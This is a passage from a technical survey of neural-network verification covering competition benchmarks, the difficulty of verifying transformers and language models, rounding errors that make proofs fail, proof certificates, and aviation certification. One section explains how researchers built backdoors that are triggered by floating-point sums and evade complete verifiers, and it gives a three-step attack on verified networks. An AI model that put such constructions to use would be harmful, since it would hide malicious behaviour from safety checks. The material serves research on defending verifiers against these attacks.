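The number of parameters in a network is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. The next table lists seven benchmarks, ordered by the size of their largest network. The third column gives the number of inputs as Ladner and colleagues count them, and the last two show how many instances each tool settled.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Instances | α,β-CROWN | SuperSimple |
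|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a learned controller | 275 | 6 | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 186 | 92 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 | 0 |
| Malware detection | 102,000–1.5 million | about 4,000 | 150 | 150 | 149 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 177 | 35 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 32 | 32 | 0 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 0 |

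The smallest network in the table, with 275 parameters, belongs to one of the hardest benchmarks. It combines a controller, a model of a quadrotor and a Lyapunov function. The specification requires the Lyapunov function to keep decreasing throughout a ring-shaped region of states. Only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved any of the benchmark's properties. The network's behaviour changes over distances that are small compared with the region, so a verifier has to divide the region into many pieces.

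The lattice networks are at the other extreme, with up to 67 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved properties of networks near that size in about eight seconds. These networks have only two inputs, so dividing the input region works well. The parameter count is also misleading, because the proposers built the networks from separate parts and stacked them into ordinary layers, leaving most weights at zero.

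For networks with many inputs, the size of the region matters more than the number of inputs. The VGG-16 specifications range from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 colour values. The first layer uses 3-by-3 pixel filters, so changing one pixel can affect only 9 of the image's 50,176 positions there. The change spreads in later layers, but most ReLU inputs probably stay on the same side of zero, and a stable ReLU adds no difficulty.

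The running times on VGG-16 fit this explanation. Vibecheck needed between 34 and 37 seconds for each of the first 15 instances, much of which is probably the fixed time needed to process such a large network. It then took 1,059 seconds for the sixteenth and ran out of time on the last two. α,β-CROWN needed more than 1,000 seconds for each of the last three. The published results do not give the number of pixels for each instance, but the last three presumably allow the most.

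Li and Nguyen's ReluSplitter benchmark isolates the effect of unstable neurons. It takes a network and a property from an older benchmark and rewrites the network so that it computes the same function with more unstable neurons. Suppose a neuron's value z always lies between 1 and 3, so the neuron is stable. One can replace z with

2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z),

which always equals z but contains two unstable ReLUs. At z = 2, the triangle relaxation now allows any value from 1.5 to 2.5. The property is exactly as true as before and harder to prove. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 120 instances in this benchmark, which includes some of the original networks. PyRAT settled 94 and SuperSimple 52.

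A larger radius makes more neurons unstable, but it also makes counterexamples more common, so the hardest cases often have a small or medium radius. The traffic-sign benchmark uses binarized networks and tests each of nine pictures at five radii. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of the 45 instances, and no tool proved any of the other nine. If the instances are in order of increasing radius, as the running times suggest, eight of those nine have the smallest radius. At that radius, the attacks mostly fail, but the relaxations are still too loose for a proof. A binarized neuron's output jumps between two values instead of changing gradually, which makes it hard to bound tightly.

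How a network is trained can matter more than all these factors, as with the two CIFAR-10 networks of the same shape in the section on training. Even networks with certified training are not easy to verify. On Kaulen's benchmark of such networks, α,β-CROWN settled 38 of 60 instances with an average time limit of six minutes.

### Why small transformers are harder than VGG-16

The two vision transformers in the competition classify CIFAR-10 images. One has two layers and splits each image into 4 patches, while the other has three layers and splits it into 16. α,β-CROWN settled only 123 of the 200 instances for the transformers, but it settled all of the instances for VGG-16, which has about 2,000 times as many parameters.

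Part of the difference comes from the specifications. For the transformers, all 3,072 colour values can change at once, each by up to 1/255. The transformer benchmark's proposers also removed every image for which they found an attack and every image that a simple CROWN-like method could verify. The VGG-16 benchmark had no such filter, and many of its instances allow only a few pixels to change.

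The rest comes from attention. For every pair of patches, a transformer computes a score by multiplying numbers that both depend on the image, whereas an ordinary layer multiplies such numbers only by fixed weights. If p and q each lie between −1 and 1, the tightest linear constraints on their product allow anything from −1 to 1 at p = q = 0, where the true product is 0. The triangle relaxation of a ReLU over the same range is off by at most 0.5. Splitting the range at zero makes the ReLU exact, but splitting both p and q at zero gives four cases, each of which can still be off by 0.25. The softmax step then applies exponentials and a division to these scores, which adds further error.

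Even these networks are simplified transformers. The proposers used fewer layers and attention heads, and replaced layer normalization, which rescales values by amounts that depend on the input, with batch normalization, which uses fixed amounts after training. The networks classify only about 60 per cent of unaltered images correctly.

One entry, the University of New South Wales tool ACT, contradicts this account. It reported proofs for all 200 transformer instances, typically in about a second each. If correct, these proofs would be a remarkable advance, but the benchmark cannot confirm them. Its proposers warn that it may not expose unsound verifiers, because they removed the images with known counterexamples. ACT came tenth overall and gave ten incorrect answers on other benchmarks. Until someone checks its proofs, the 123 instances that α,β-CROWN settled are a safer measure of what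 current tools can prove.

### Language models

safeNLP is the only language benchmark in the regular track, and its proofs cover only a small classifier, not the language model that turns sentences into numbers. Both leading tools settled every instance. They proved that the classifier gives the intended answer throughout 418 of the boxes of sentence embeddings and found counterexamples in the other 662. So the classifier fails somewhere in 61 per cent of the boxes, even though its training targeted those same boxes. Many of these failures may occur at points that no real sentence produces.

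GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has 124 million parameters in its smallest version, about 1,600 times as many as the larger vision transformer. Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024, has a version with 405 billion parameters, more than five million times as many as that vision transformer.

Size alone would not rule out verification, as VGG-16 shows, but the conditions that made that network manageable do not carry over well to text. Replacing a word changes the whole list of numbers that represents it, often by a large amount, and attention passes the change on to every later position. The number of pairs of positions that attention compares also grows with the length of the text. A head in the larger vision transformer compares about 256 pairs. In a language model where attention covers only the current and earlier positions, a prompt of 1,000 tokens gives about 500,000 pairs for every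 head in every layer.

A language model also writes one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. A property of a whole answer is therefore a closed-loop property, and errors accumulate as they do in the analysis of controllers. The vision-transformer proofs cover a single pass through the network, so a comparable proof for a language model would cover the choice of one token.

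Several weaker guarantees are available for larger models and are easy to confuse with proofs about all inputs. NNV and n2v offer statistical verification, which runs the network on sampled inputs and uses conformal prediction to derive limits that hold with a stated probability for further inputs from the same source. NNV's developers say that this scales better to large networks. Even if 10,000 randomly drawn prompts all gave acceptable answers, this would only limit how common bad prompts are, as with the votes in randomized smoothing. Someone who searches deliberately may still find one quickly. The competition's totals do not separate statistical answers from deterministic proofs.

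Another approach examines the possible replies to a given prompt. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) uses PCTL, a logic for statements such as "the probability of an error within ten steps is below 1 per cent". A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so its possible replies form a tree, and a program can calculate such probabilities by exploring the tree. Keeping only the three most likely tokens at each of ten steps gives 59,049 replies. The result holds for one prompt and the branches explored, whereas a robustness proof covers a whole region of inputs.

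A third kind of proof shows that a computation took place as claimed. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) describes zkGPT, which can produce a proof of about 101 kilobytes in under 25 seconds that an output came from running GPT-2 on a given input. A customer can use the proof to check that a company ran the promised model, but the proof doesn't show whether the answer is harmful. The method works with low-precision arithmetic and does not yet cover generating long texts.

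Some researchers are working on the gap. The α,β-CROWN team proposed the vision transformer benchmark to encourage methods for such networks, and the NeuralSAT team has a 2026 paper on a method called ZonoGPT, which its title presents as a step towards verifying large GPT models. But Kaulen, drawing on his experience with certified training, warns that complete verification is becoming a major bottleneck even for image classifiers with seven layers, and that better training has limited practical value if verifying the resulting networks takes too much computation.

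The disagreement is largely about whether large models can be designed to make certification easier. The networks with up to two billion parameters in the section on training have certificates because their designers limited how fast each layer's output can change as its input changes. Nobody has yet shown that a language model with such a limit can be useful. If none can, verifiers would have to analyse ordinary transformers, and they already have difficulty with ones with two or three layers.

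safeNLP's proposers suggest a way to use small proofs in the meantime, which is to place a verified classifier in front of a large language model as a filter. It could, for example, recognize when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, and pass the question to a fixed, truthful reply. The proof would then cover the classifier's decision within the chosen boxes. Any question that the filter let through would still reach a model about which nothing has been proved.

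## When a proof and the running program disagree

Most verifiers prove properties of a network that computes with real numbers, but a computer rounds the result of nearly every operation. Networks usually run in 32-bit floating point, which keeps 24 significant binary digits. This format can represent every whole number up to 2^24 (16,777,216), but only every second one just above that. If a program adds 1 to 2^24, the exact result lies halfway between two representable numbers, and the standard rule rounds it back to 2^24. The order of additions can therefore change the result:

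- (2^24 + 1) − 2^24 = 0
- (2^24 − 2^24) + 1 = 1

A sum like this can make a proof fail to hold for the running program. Suppose the network in the running example computes A's constant score as 1.5 + (1 + 2^24 − 2^24). With real numbers this is 2.5, and the proof that B's score stays below it is correct. A 32-bit program that evaluates the bracket from left to right gets 0 for the bracket, so A scores only 1.5. The input (1, 0), where B scores 2, is then a counterexample. The same program in 64 bits gives 2.5.

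Ordinary networks contain no such sums, and their rounding errors are tiny. In the original running example, the smallest margin is 0.5, about four million times the gap between neighbouring 32-bit numbers just above 1. Rounding can change a prediction only if the margin is extremely small or large intermediate values cancel out, and researchers have exploited both possibilities.

### Networks that were declared robust and were not

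Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, looked for inputs with extremely small margins. They trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and checked them with MIPVerify, a complete verifier that uses mixed-integer programming. Their attack has three steps:

1. Take an image for which the verifier proves robustness, and darken it until the proof only just succeeds.
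2. Use the verifier to find the image in the ball with the smallest margin, which is now barely above zero.
3. Change small patches of that image at random, by at most 0.0000002 per value, and keep the changes that lower the margin in the running program. Stop when the program misclassifies the image.

The last step works because rounding errors vary irregularly. When Jia and Rinard changed one value of an image by less than a millionth, the scores jumped up and down, although no ReLU switched between active and inactive. They attacked five implementations of convolution in PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, and found misclassified images for each. Each needed its own search because the errors differ between implementations.

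These images lie at the edge of what the verifier can prove, and a camera would hardly ever produce one by accident. An attacker who controls the network's weights does not need them. Zombori and colleagues showed this in 2021 by hiding a backdoor, a harmful behaviour that a trigger in the input switches on. A complete verifier still declared the network robust on inputs with the trigger. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) report in *No Soundness in the Real World* that the attack exploited numerical errors in the verifier's mixed-integer solver. When they tried the attack on other tools, those that used only bound propagation found the backdoor.

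### Backdoors that depend on the machine

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity then built backdoors that bound propagation misses too. They call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds contain the exact result, and practically sound if they contain every result the deployed program can produce. The program may produce different results for the same input because parallel hardware can add the terms of a long sum in a different order from one run to the next.

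They started from an MNIST classifier and added a neuron whose weights are the terms of a sum like the one above. The sum has one value in the verifier's arithmetic and another on the target machine, where it makes the network give wrong answers. In the table, ω is the value at which adding 1 stops having any effect, which is 2^24 in 32-bit arithmetic and 2^53 in 64-bit arithmetic. The last column shows how many of ten verifier configurations found the backdoor for all the first 100 test images.

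| Trigger | Sum in the added neuron | Found by |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | ω + 1 − ω | 0 of 10 |
| Order of additions | fifteen blocks, each adding ω in four parts, then 1, then subtracting ω in four parts | 10 of 10 |
| Order of additions | 512 terms of 1/256, then ω − ω | 4 of 10 |
| Order of additions | 512 ones, then ω − ω | 0 of 10 |

The tools included MIPVerify, DeepPoly, β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN. Szász and colleagues attribute the four successes in the third row to luck, since the tools' bounds happened to be wide enough to include the harmful value.

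The backdoors in the first three rows also worked in practice. The altered networks classified 98.11 per cent of test images correctly in normal operation and 0.11 per cent when the backdoor was triggered. One of them, running in PyTorch on a graphics processor, was accurate when given ten images at a time and almost always wrong when given one at a time. The backdoor in the last row did not trigger in any of the eight environments the researchers tried. They argue that a verifier should find it anyway, because it is very hard to work out which orders a complex system might use.

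### Rounding outwards

A common defence against rounding errors is to widen every interval slightly by rounding its lower limit down and its upper limit up. For the 32-bit sum 1 + 2^24 − 2^24, worked from left to right, the addition gives the interval from 16,777,216 to 16,777,218. Subtracting 2^24 leaves the interval from 0 to 2, which contains both values a program might compute.

However, the result depends on the order of operations. If the verifier subtracts first, it gets exactly 0 and then exactly 1, so it never rounds and its interval contains only 1. A program that adds from left to right still gets 0. A 64-bit verifier gets exactly 1 in any order. Szász and colleagues prove that outward rounding is practically sound if the verifier uses the same order and precision as the program, but that it can fail if the order is unknown. Always adding the largest numbers first does not solve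 the problem, and they suspect that finding the worst order is NP-hard.

Making deployed programs always add in the same order would help. *TAO* (2025) describes libraries that guarantee this, but they are considerably slower and require considerable engineering work. Jia and Rinard also suggest quantized networks, because these use whole numbers instead of floating-point numbers.

Some developers claim that their verifiers account for rounding. In a description that Ladner and colleagues reproduce, PyRAT's developers claim floating-point soundness for analyses on a CPU. PyRAT ran on a machine with a graphics processor in the 2026 competition, so the claim may not cover all of its proofs there.

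### Requiring a larger margin

A verifier can also allow for rounding without knowing the order of additions. By a classical result, adding n numbers in any order produces an error of at most about

(n − 1) · u · (the sum of their absolute values),

where u is 2^−24 for 32-bit arithmetic. For the three numbers 1, 2^24 and −2^24, the bound is about 4. The actual error is at most 1, so the bound is too cautious, but it holds for every order. The verifier can then require the margin to exceed the largest possible rounding error.

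*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) does this for Lipschitz certificates. It requires the margin at the input to exceed K·ε + E rather than the usual K·ε, where K is the Lipschitz bound and E covers rounding both at the input and everywhere else in the ball. In the running example at (0, 0), an E of 0.1 would reduce the certified radius from 1.25 to 1.2. Increasing K instead would not work, because rounding can change the output by a fixed amount between two inputs that are arbitrarily close together.

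Murray tested whether ordinary certificates need this correction, using a certifier whose code has been formally proved correct under the assumption that networks compute with real numbers. On three normally trained image classifiers, the search found false certificates only at radii of about two millionths or less, and none for ordinary test images at the usual radii.

Murray then altered the MNIST network by adding a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and cancelling the effect in the next layer. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, but in 32-bit arithmetic it makes the rounding errors about a million times larger. Accuracy fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 per cent, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images as robust. For 24 of those, Murray found a nearby image that the running network classified differently. On a similarly altered CIFAR-10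 network, 370 certificates, or 7.9 per cent, were false. The true counts may be higher, because the search can miss cases.

Murray's new check rejects all the known false certificates, but it also rejects some inputs that may be robust. The table shows the percentage of test inputs certified on normally trained networks in 32-bit arithmetic. For the last column, Murray tightened E using measurements from 64-bit runs of the network.

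| Data | Ignoring rounding | With E | With measured E |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 82.88 | 76.76 | 81.62 |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |

The large loss on CIFAR-10 comes more from the task than from the network. Rounding errors grow with the size of the input, while K·ε grows with the radius, and CIFAR-10 images are large compared with the radius. A network of the same design that recognizes handwritten characters lost only about one percentage point.

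Bound propagation can lose far more certificates when it accounts for rounding. ERAN, a tool that includes DeepPoly, has a version for graphics processors that widens its bounds to cover rounding. With this widening, the share of images in the same CIFAR-10 test that were both classified correctly and proved robust fell from 41.26 to 3.00 per cent, even though Murray had set the tool to undercount the 32-bit errors. Neither tool lost any certificates when accounting for rounding in 64-bit arithmetic, but neither could certify anything in 16-bit arithmetic.

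### Verifying the code instead of the network

Another approach is to verify the program that computes the network, including its number formats and the order of its operations. Software verifiers already do this for ordinary programs. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) tested eight of them on NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a collection of 912 verification tasks on neural-network code in C. The tasks range from single activation functions to whole networks with up to 170,000 parameters.

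One task concerns SoftSign, the activation function x/(|x| + 1). With real numbers, it never decreases as x increases. In 32-bit arithmetic, it gives 0.9375 at x = 15 but about 0.93749994 at x = 15.00000286, so a property with a one-line proof for real numbers is false for the program.

Manino and colleagues needed to know the right answers to grade the verifiers. For small functions, they tested every input, which is feasible because a single 32-bit number has only about 4.3 billion values. They designed many of the larger tasks so that the way they built each task determined its answer.

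On average, the verifiers answered 11 per cent of the tasks correctly and 3 per cent incorrectly, and gave no usable answer on the rest. About one in five of their definite answers was wrong. They could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time. Many lack full support for C's standard mathematical functions, but giving them explicit code for those functions hardly helped. Most of the tools improved considerably between 2023 and 2024, after the release of an earlier version of the benchmark. The new version became part of the annual software verification competition in 2026, which may encourage further progress.

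### Mistakes in the verifiers

Verifiers can also have ordinary programming errors, which may lead to false proofs that nobody notices. Two benchmarks in the verifiers' competition address this problem.

Edoardo Manino's SAT ReLU benchmark encodes 100 random 3-SAT puzzles as networks, using a construction like the one in the section on exact solvers. The puzzles have between 2 and 100 variables. Half have a solution and half do not, so the correct verdict on each is known in advance. A verifier that reports a proof for a solvable puzzle must contain an error.

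SoundnessBench, from the α,β-CROWN team, uses networks more like ordinary image classifiers, with up to 1.7 million parameters. In some of its 60 instances, the proposers planted counterexamples that standard attacks are unlikely to find. These test for faulty proof procedures that easier benchmarks miss. If a verifier runs an attack before attempting a proof, the attack will find any easy counterexample and the faulty procedure will never run.

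The competition does not yet use these known answers for scoring. A proof counts as wrong only if another tool supplies a valid counterexample, though the organizers plan to explore using the known answers. Ladner and colleagues give these totals of incorrect results for the regular track in 2026:

| Tool | Incorrect results, including missing counterexamples |
|---|---|
| Agate | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 |
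| nnenum | 58 |
| SuperSimple | 14 |
| ACT | 10 |
| SobolBox | 2 |
| CORA | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 |

The totals combine false proofs with missing or invalid counterexamples, so some of NeuralSAT's 94 may not be false proofs. Agate's developer says a last-minute bug corrupted the counterexamples the tool wrote out, which contributed to its score of zero.

A tool with few incorrect results may still be unsound. SobolBox reports a property as proved if an extensive search of sample inputs finds no violation. Its developer acknowledges that this is unsound, yet only two of its results counted as incorrect. ACT's developers try to catch errors by running the network on sample inputs and checking that every value lies within the computed bounds. A value outside the bounds reveals a bug, but a bug can go undetected if all the sampled values fall inside them.

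### Counterexamples that fail on another machine

Even checking a counterexample can be difficult. After the 2025 competition, the organizers ran some of the reported counterexamples on different hardware and found that rounding had changed the outputs. In *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*, Wu (2025) told the field's mailing list that some inputs violated the property on one machine but not on another.

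The organizers therefore published two sets of results, one accepting only exact violations and the other allowing a tolerance of one millionth. The tolerance also affected proofs, because each additional counterexample accepted contradicted any tool that had declared the same property proved. Kaulen and colleagues report that with the tolerance, SobolBox's incorrect results rose from 55 to 437, CORA's from 2 to 20, and NNV's from none to 19. Only fifth and sixth place changed in the overall ranking.

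A tolerance can also change the property being checked. Suppose A's constant score in the running example is 2.00005. B's score never exceeds 2, so the property is true. With a tolerance of 0.0001, however, the input (1, 0) would count as a counterexample, because B's score there is 2, which is within the tolerance of A's. One tool could prove the property and another could refute it, and both answers would be acceptable under the rules.

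For 2026 the organizers required the input to meet the specification exactly. They then ran the network on it in a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running trained networks, on a CPU. There were three possible outcomes:

- If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is correct, and any tool that claimed a proof loses points.
- If the output violates the property only with a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool gets full points, but the result does not count against other tools' proofs.
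- Otherwise the counterexample is incorrect.

In the example with 2.00005, both tools would now earn points and neither would lose any. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise. A fixed program makes the verdicts reproducible, but a borderline counterexample may still fail in another program.

### Proofs that a second program can check

A proof certificate is a record of a verifier's reasoning that a separate, simpler program can check. Users then need to trust only the checker, even if the verifier is large, badly written or the work of an AI system.

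For a ReLU network, the certificate can consist of the case splits and, for each case, a short calculation that rules out a violation. In the running example, a violation means that y is at least 2.5. The certificate lists known inequalities and a multiplier for each:

| Case | Inequalities and multipliers | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| First neuron inactive | h2 ≤ 0.5·(x1 − x2) + 1, times 1; x1 ≤ 1, times 0.5; −x2 ≤ 1, times 0.5 | y ≤ 2 |
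| First active, second inactive | x1 ≤ 1, times 1; x2 ≤ 1, times 1 | y ≤ 2 |
| Both active | x1 ≤ 1, times 2 | y ≤ 2 |

The checker confirms that the three cases cover every possibility and that each inequality holds in its case. It then multiplies the inequalities by their multipliers and adds them. Each sum contradicts y ≥ 2.5, so the property holds. The checker does not have to repeat the difficult part, which is choosing the splits and finding the multipliers. It can also calculate with exact fractions, so rounding errors in the verifier cannot produce a false proof. Farkas's lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution.

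The main difficulty is the size of the certificate. A search with 500,000 branches, like the β-CROWN searches described earlier, would need a certificate of half a billion numbers if each branch had 1,000 multipliers.

A certificate of this kind is also about the network as a real-number function. In the version of the running example with the cancelling sum, an exact checker would accept the proof, but the 32-bit program would still misclassify (1, 0). To cover the running program, the certificate would also have to bound the program's rounding errors.

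Ladner and colleagues cite work by the groups behind Marabou and NeuralSAT on producing certificates. Omri Isac, Clark Barrett, Min Zhang and Guy Katz published *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* in 2022. NeuralSAT's developers, Hai Duong and ThanhVu Nguyen, published *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* with Matthew Dwyer in 2026. A 2025 paper by Yizhak Elboher and others covers certificates for verifiers that first simplify the network. The competition does not yet require certificates for "proved" verdicts, but its organizers list this as a long-term goal.

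## From a verified network to a claim about a system in use

A proof about a network supports a claim about the safety of a car or an aircraft only in combination with four premises:

1. The specification captures what matters for safety.
2. The inputs that the network receives in use fall inside the verified region.
3. The verified model is the program that runs.
4. The rest of the system preserves the property.

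Suppose a car maker has a classifier for traffic signs and 1,000 test images. On 600 of them, the network gives the right answer and a verifier has proved it robust at an L∞ radius of 2/255. The other 400 are images the network gets wrong, images with a known counterexample, and images on which the verifier ran out of time. The car maker wants to conclude that the car will obey traffic signs.

### Whether the property is the right one

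For a photograph of a stop sign, the proof rules out one kind of error, a change of label caused by a small change to the pixels. Signs on the road are more often hard to read because of a sticker, low sun or a branch, which change some pixels by far more than 2/255. The specification also treats all errors alike, although mistaking a stop sign for a priority sign is far more dangerous than reading a speed limit of 80 as 60.

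The car maker can respond by listing the dangerous confusions and specifying, for instance, that no rotation of up to 5 degrees and no moderate change in brightness turns a stop sign into a priority sign. This is closer to what matters, and the verifier has to compare only two scores. But the list contains only hazards that somebody has thought of and can describe mathematically. Road tests can reveal more hazards, but people still have to judge whether the list is long enough.

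### What is known about the next image

The car's camera now photographs another sign. The 600 proofs cover the new picture only if it is within 2/255 of one of those 600 test images in every colour value, which practically never happens.

The car maker's knowledge of the new picture is statistical. If the 1,000 test images are a random sample of the pictures the camera takes, then between about 57 and 63 per cent of those pictures (with 95 per cent confidence) are classified correctly and can be proved robust by the verifier. The next picture therefore has about a 60 per cent chance of being one of them. If it is, an attacker who changes each colour value by up to 2 steps cannot cause an error, which an ordinary accuracy test cannot guarantee. If it is one of the other 40 per cent, there is no guarantee, although the network may well classify it correctly. The 60 per cent figure no longer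 applies in snow or in a country with different signs.

The car maker could also run the verifier on the new picture. A proof would show that the label stays the same throughout the ball around the picture, but not that the label is correct, because the verifier isn't given the correct label. Time is also a problem. De Palma's verification took about 11 seconds per small CIFAR-10 image at this radius, and a car at 50 kilometres per hour travels about 150 metres in that time. A network with a built-in Lipschitz limit would provide its certificate immediately.

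Clavière's *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods* presents an attempt by the avionics company Collins Aerospace to replace the statistical statement with a mathematical bound on a network's error on unseen inputs. Any such bound needs an assumption about the correct outputs between known examples, such as a limit on how fast those outputs can change. Engineers can often justify such an assumption for a physical quantity, but it is hard to see what it would be for the meaning of a photograph.

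### Runtime monitors

A runtime monitor checks the second premise while the system operates. For the Audi steering network described earlier, the verified region was the range of neuron values seen in training, and the proof applies as long as the monitor finds no value outside that range.

Cheng and colleagues chose this region because allowing every possible image gave useless results. The verifier always found counterexamples, such as images without any texture, that experts rejected because no camera on a road would produce them. But a separate range for each neuron was often too loose. Suppose two neighbouring neurons both took values from 0 to 1 in training but never differed by more than 0.1. The two ranges still allow one neuron to be 0 while the other is 1. So Cheng and colleagues sometimes also recorded the smallest and largest difference between neighbouring neurons.

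The same idea would not work with the 600 balls around the test images, because nearly every new picture would set off the alarm. A useful monitor needs a verified region that contains most ordinary inputs. The data for the Audi region came from one stretch of the German A9 motorway, so other roads might well cause frequent alarms. An alarm means only that the proof doesn't apply. The car then needs a safe response, such as slowing down or handing control to the driver.

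Even when the monitor is silent, the network may have processed the scene incorrectly, since an unfamiliar sign can produce ordinary neuron values. The Audi proof also leaves out right-hand bends that its small classifier fails to recognize. Cheng and colleagues write γ for the probability that an image shows such a bend. If 10 per cent of images show a right-hand bend and the classifier misses one in fifty of those, γ is 0.002, and the guarantee holds with a probability of 0.998. The guarantee is therefore statistical, and it depends on the images coming from the same source as before.

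### The program and its surroundings

The network that the verifier analyses often differs from the one that runs in the car. Engineers remove the parts needed only for training, convert the network to another file format, and may switch to fixed-point numbers or a faster way of computing convolutions. Rounding errors alone can invalidate a proof. The car maker can account for these differences by verifying the converted network, requiring a margin larger than any possible rounding error, and repeating the proof after every update.

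The fourth premise concerns the rest of the car's system. One program finds the sign in the camera's picture and cuts it out, and another decides whether to brake. If the first program overlooks a stop sign, the classifier never receives it and the proof about the classifier doesn't help. Other parts of the system can also correct the classifier's errors, for instance by taking a majority vote of its answers for ten successive pictures. This helps against random noise but not against a sticker, which appears in all ten.

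The usual response is to write a second proof about the surrounding programs that assumes the network's property. The two proofs then have to fit together, which is difficult because they describe different things.

### The embedding gap

A proof about a car deals with metres and wind speeds, whereas a network receives a list of numbers without units. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, in *Vehicle*, call the function that turns real quantities into the network's inputs an embedding, and divide the whole proof into three steps:

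1. If a component has a property Φ, stated in real quantities, the system is safe.
2. If a network has a property Ξ, stated about its input and output numbers, then the network together with the conversions has Φ.
3. The trained network has Ξ.

The first step suits interactive theorem provers such as Agda, in which a person writes the proof and the computer checks it. Verifiers such as Marabou can carry out the third. Neither kind of tool is good at the second step. Verifiers cannot reason about arbitrary conversion code. In a theorem prover, a person would have to write out and reason about Ξ, which may involve tens of thousands of numbers with no obvious meaning. Daggitt and colleagues call the lack of a practical method for this step the embedding gap. Engineers usually write the specification three times, for training, for the verifier and for the theorem prover, and can rely only on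 their own judgement to tell whether the three versions agree.

Their example is a car on a straight road 6 metres wide, in a cross-wind. The wind speed changes by at most 1 in each time step, and the sensor's reading of the car's sideways position is wrong by at most 0.25 metres. The network receives the current and previous readings and outputs a change in the car's sideways velocity. Property Φ requires that whenever both readings are within 3.25 metres of the centre,

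2 · (current reading) − (previous reading) + output

lies between −1.25 and 1.25.

The limit of 1.25 follows from the physics. If the car moves sideways in each step by its velocity plus the wind speed, its next position equals this expression plus the change in the wind and the effect of the sensor errors. The change in the wind adds at most 1, and the errors add at most 0.75 because the current reading counts twice. The next position is therefore less than 1.25 + 1 + 0.75 = 3 metres from the centre, so the car is still on the road, and the same argument applies to every later step. Daggitt and colleagues proved this part in Agda.

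Their network does not receive metres. The program rescales readings between −4 and 4 metres to numbers between 0 and 1, so the limits of −3.25 and 3.25 metres become 0.09375 and 0.90625. One of the two ways to violate Φ becomes

16·x0 − 8·x1 + y ≤ 2.75,

where x0 and x1 are the rescaled current and previous readings and y is the output. An engineer who knows all about cars would not recognize a road in this inequality.

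This makes mistakes easy to overlook. Suppose the car gets a new sensor, whose software rescales readings between −5 and 5 metres to numbers between 0 and 1. The network and the inequality haven't changed, so Marabou still proves Ξ. Suppose also that the network kept the expression in Φ at 0 with the old sensor. For a current reading of 3.25 metres and a previous one of 0, it used to output −6.5. With the new sensor it outputs −5.2, so the expression equals 1.3 and Φ is false.

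The tool Vehicle addresses this problem by having the user write Φ and the rescaling once, in metres. It then generates a loss function for training, the queries for Marabou and a statement for Agda. If the user enters the new sensor's rescaling, the queries change and Marabou finds the violation.

Vehicle can do this because the rescaling is a short formula. With the traffic sign, the conversion from the world to the network's input depends on the weather, the lens and the camera, and nobody has a formula for those. The proof about the taxiing aircraft used an image generator as an approximate substitute.

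### What standards and authorities ask for

Standards bodies and aviation authorities consider formal proof promising evidence but do not yet require it. The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 (ISO, August 2023) provides a methodology for selecting, applying and managing formal methods to prove that a network is robust. It covers techniques such as solvers, abstract interpretation and reachability analysis, and allows for a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. A company can use the standard to organize a proof, but a proof of robustness supports only part of a safety claim.

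Aviation has more detailed guidance, partly because one of the usual checks on avionics software, measuring how much of the program the tests have exercised, does not work for neural networks. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree, so a single test can reach 100 per cent coverage.

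The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) therefore studied formal methods with Collins Aerospace. Their April 2023 report, which EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* summarizes, describes tests on a network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing in an aircraft will last, so that ground crews can plan maintenance. Slides from HCSS (2023), a conference on high-confidence software, list stability, robustness and monotonicity as the properties checked. The partners concluded that formal methods can provide evidence for several of EASA's objectives, but that the tools need to handle larger networks. They did not recommend a particular method.

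EASA's concept paper of March 2024 sets out what a company should demonstrate about a trained model. For robustness in adverse conditions, EASA calls formal methods promising but apparently limited to local evaluations. It suggests using a mixed-integer solver to find adversarial inputs, which serve as test cases, and then retraining the network on them. The wording is stronger on the third premise. A company must check that converting and optimizing the model has not damaged its properties, and EASA expects this to require specific methods, such as formal ones. But EASA describes the paper as a first set of objectives, not as definitive guidance.

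The formal rules were still in preparation in 2026. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's AI Act. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reports that a second proposal, due in 2026, will apply them to the separate branches of aviation. A new draft of the concept paper covers reinforcement learning and operations with no human present, and EASA (2026) invited comments on it until 12 August. In a September explanation of its approach for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) asks for verification, validation and robustness testing but does not mention formal methods.

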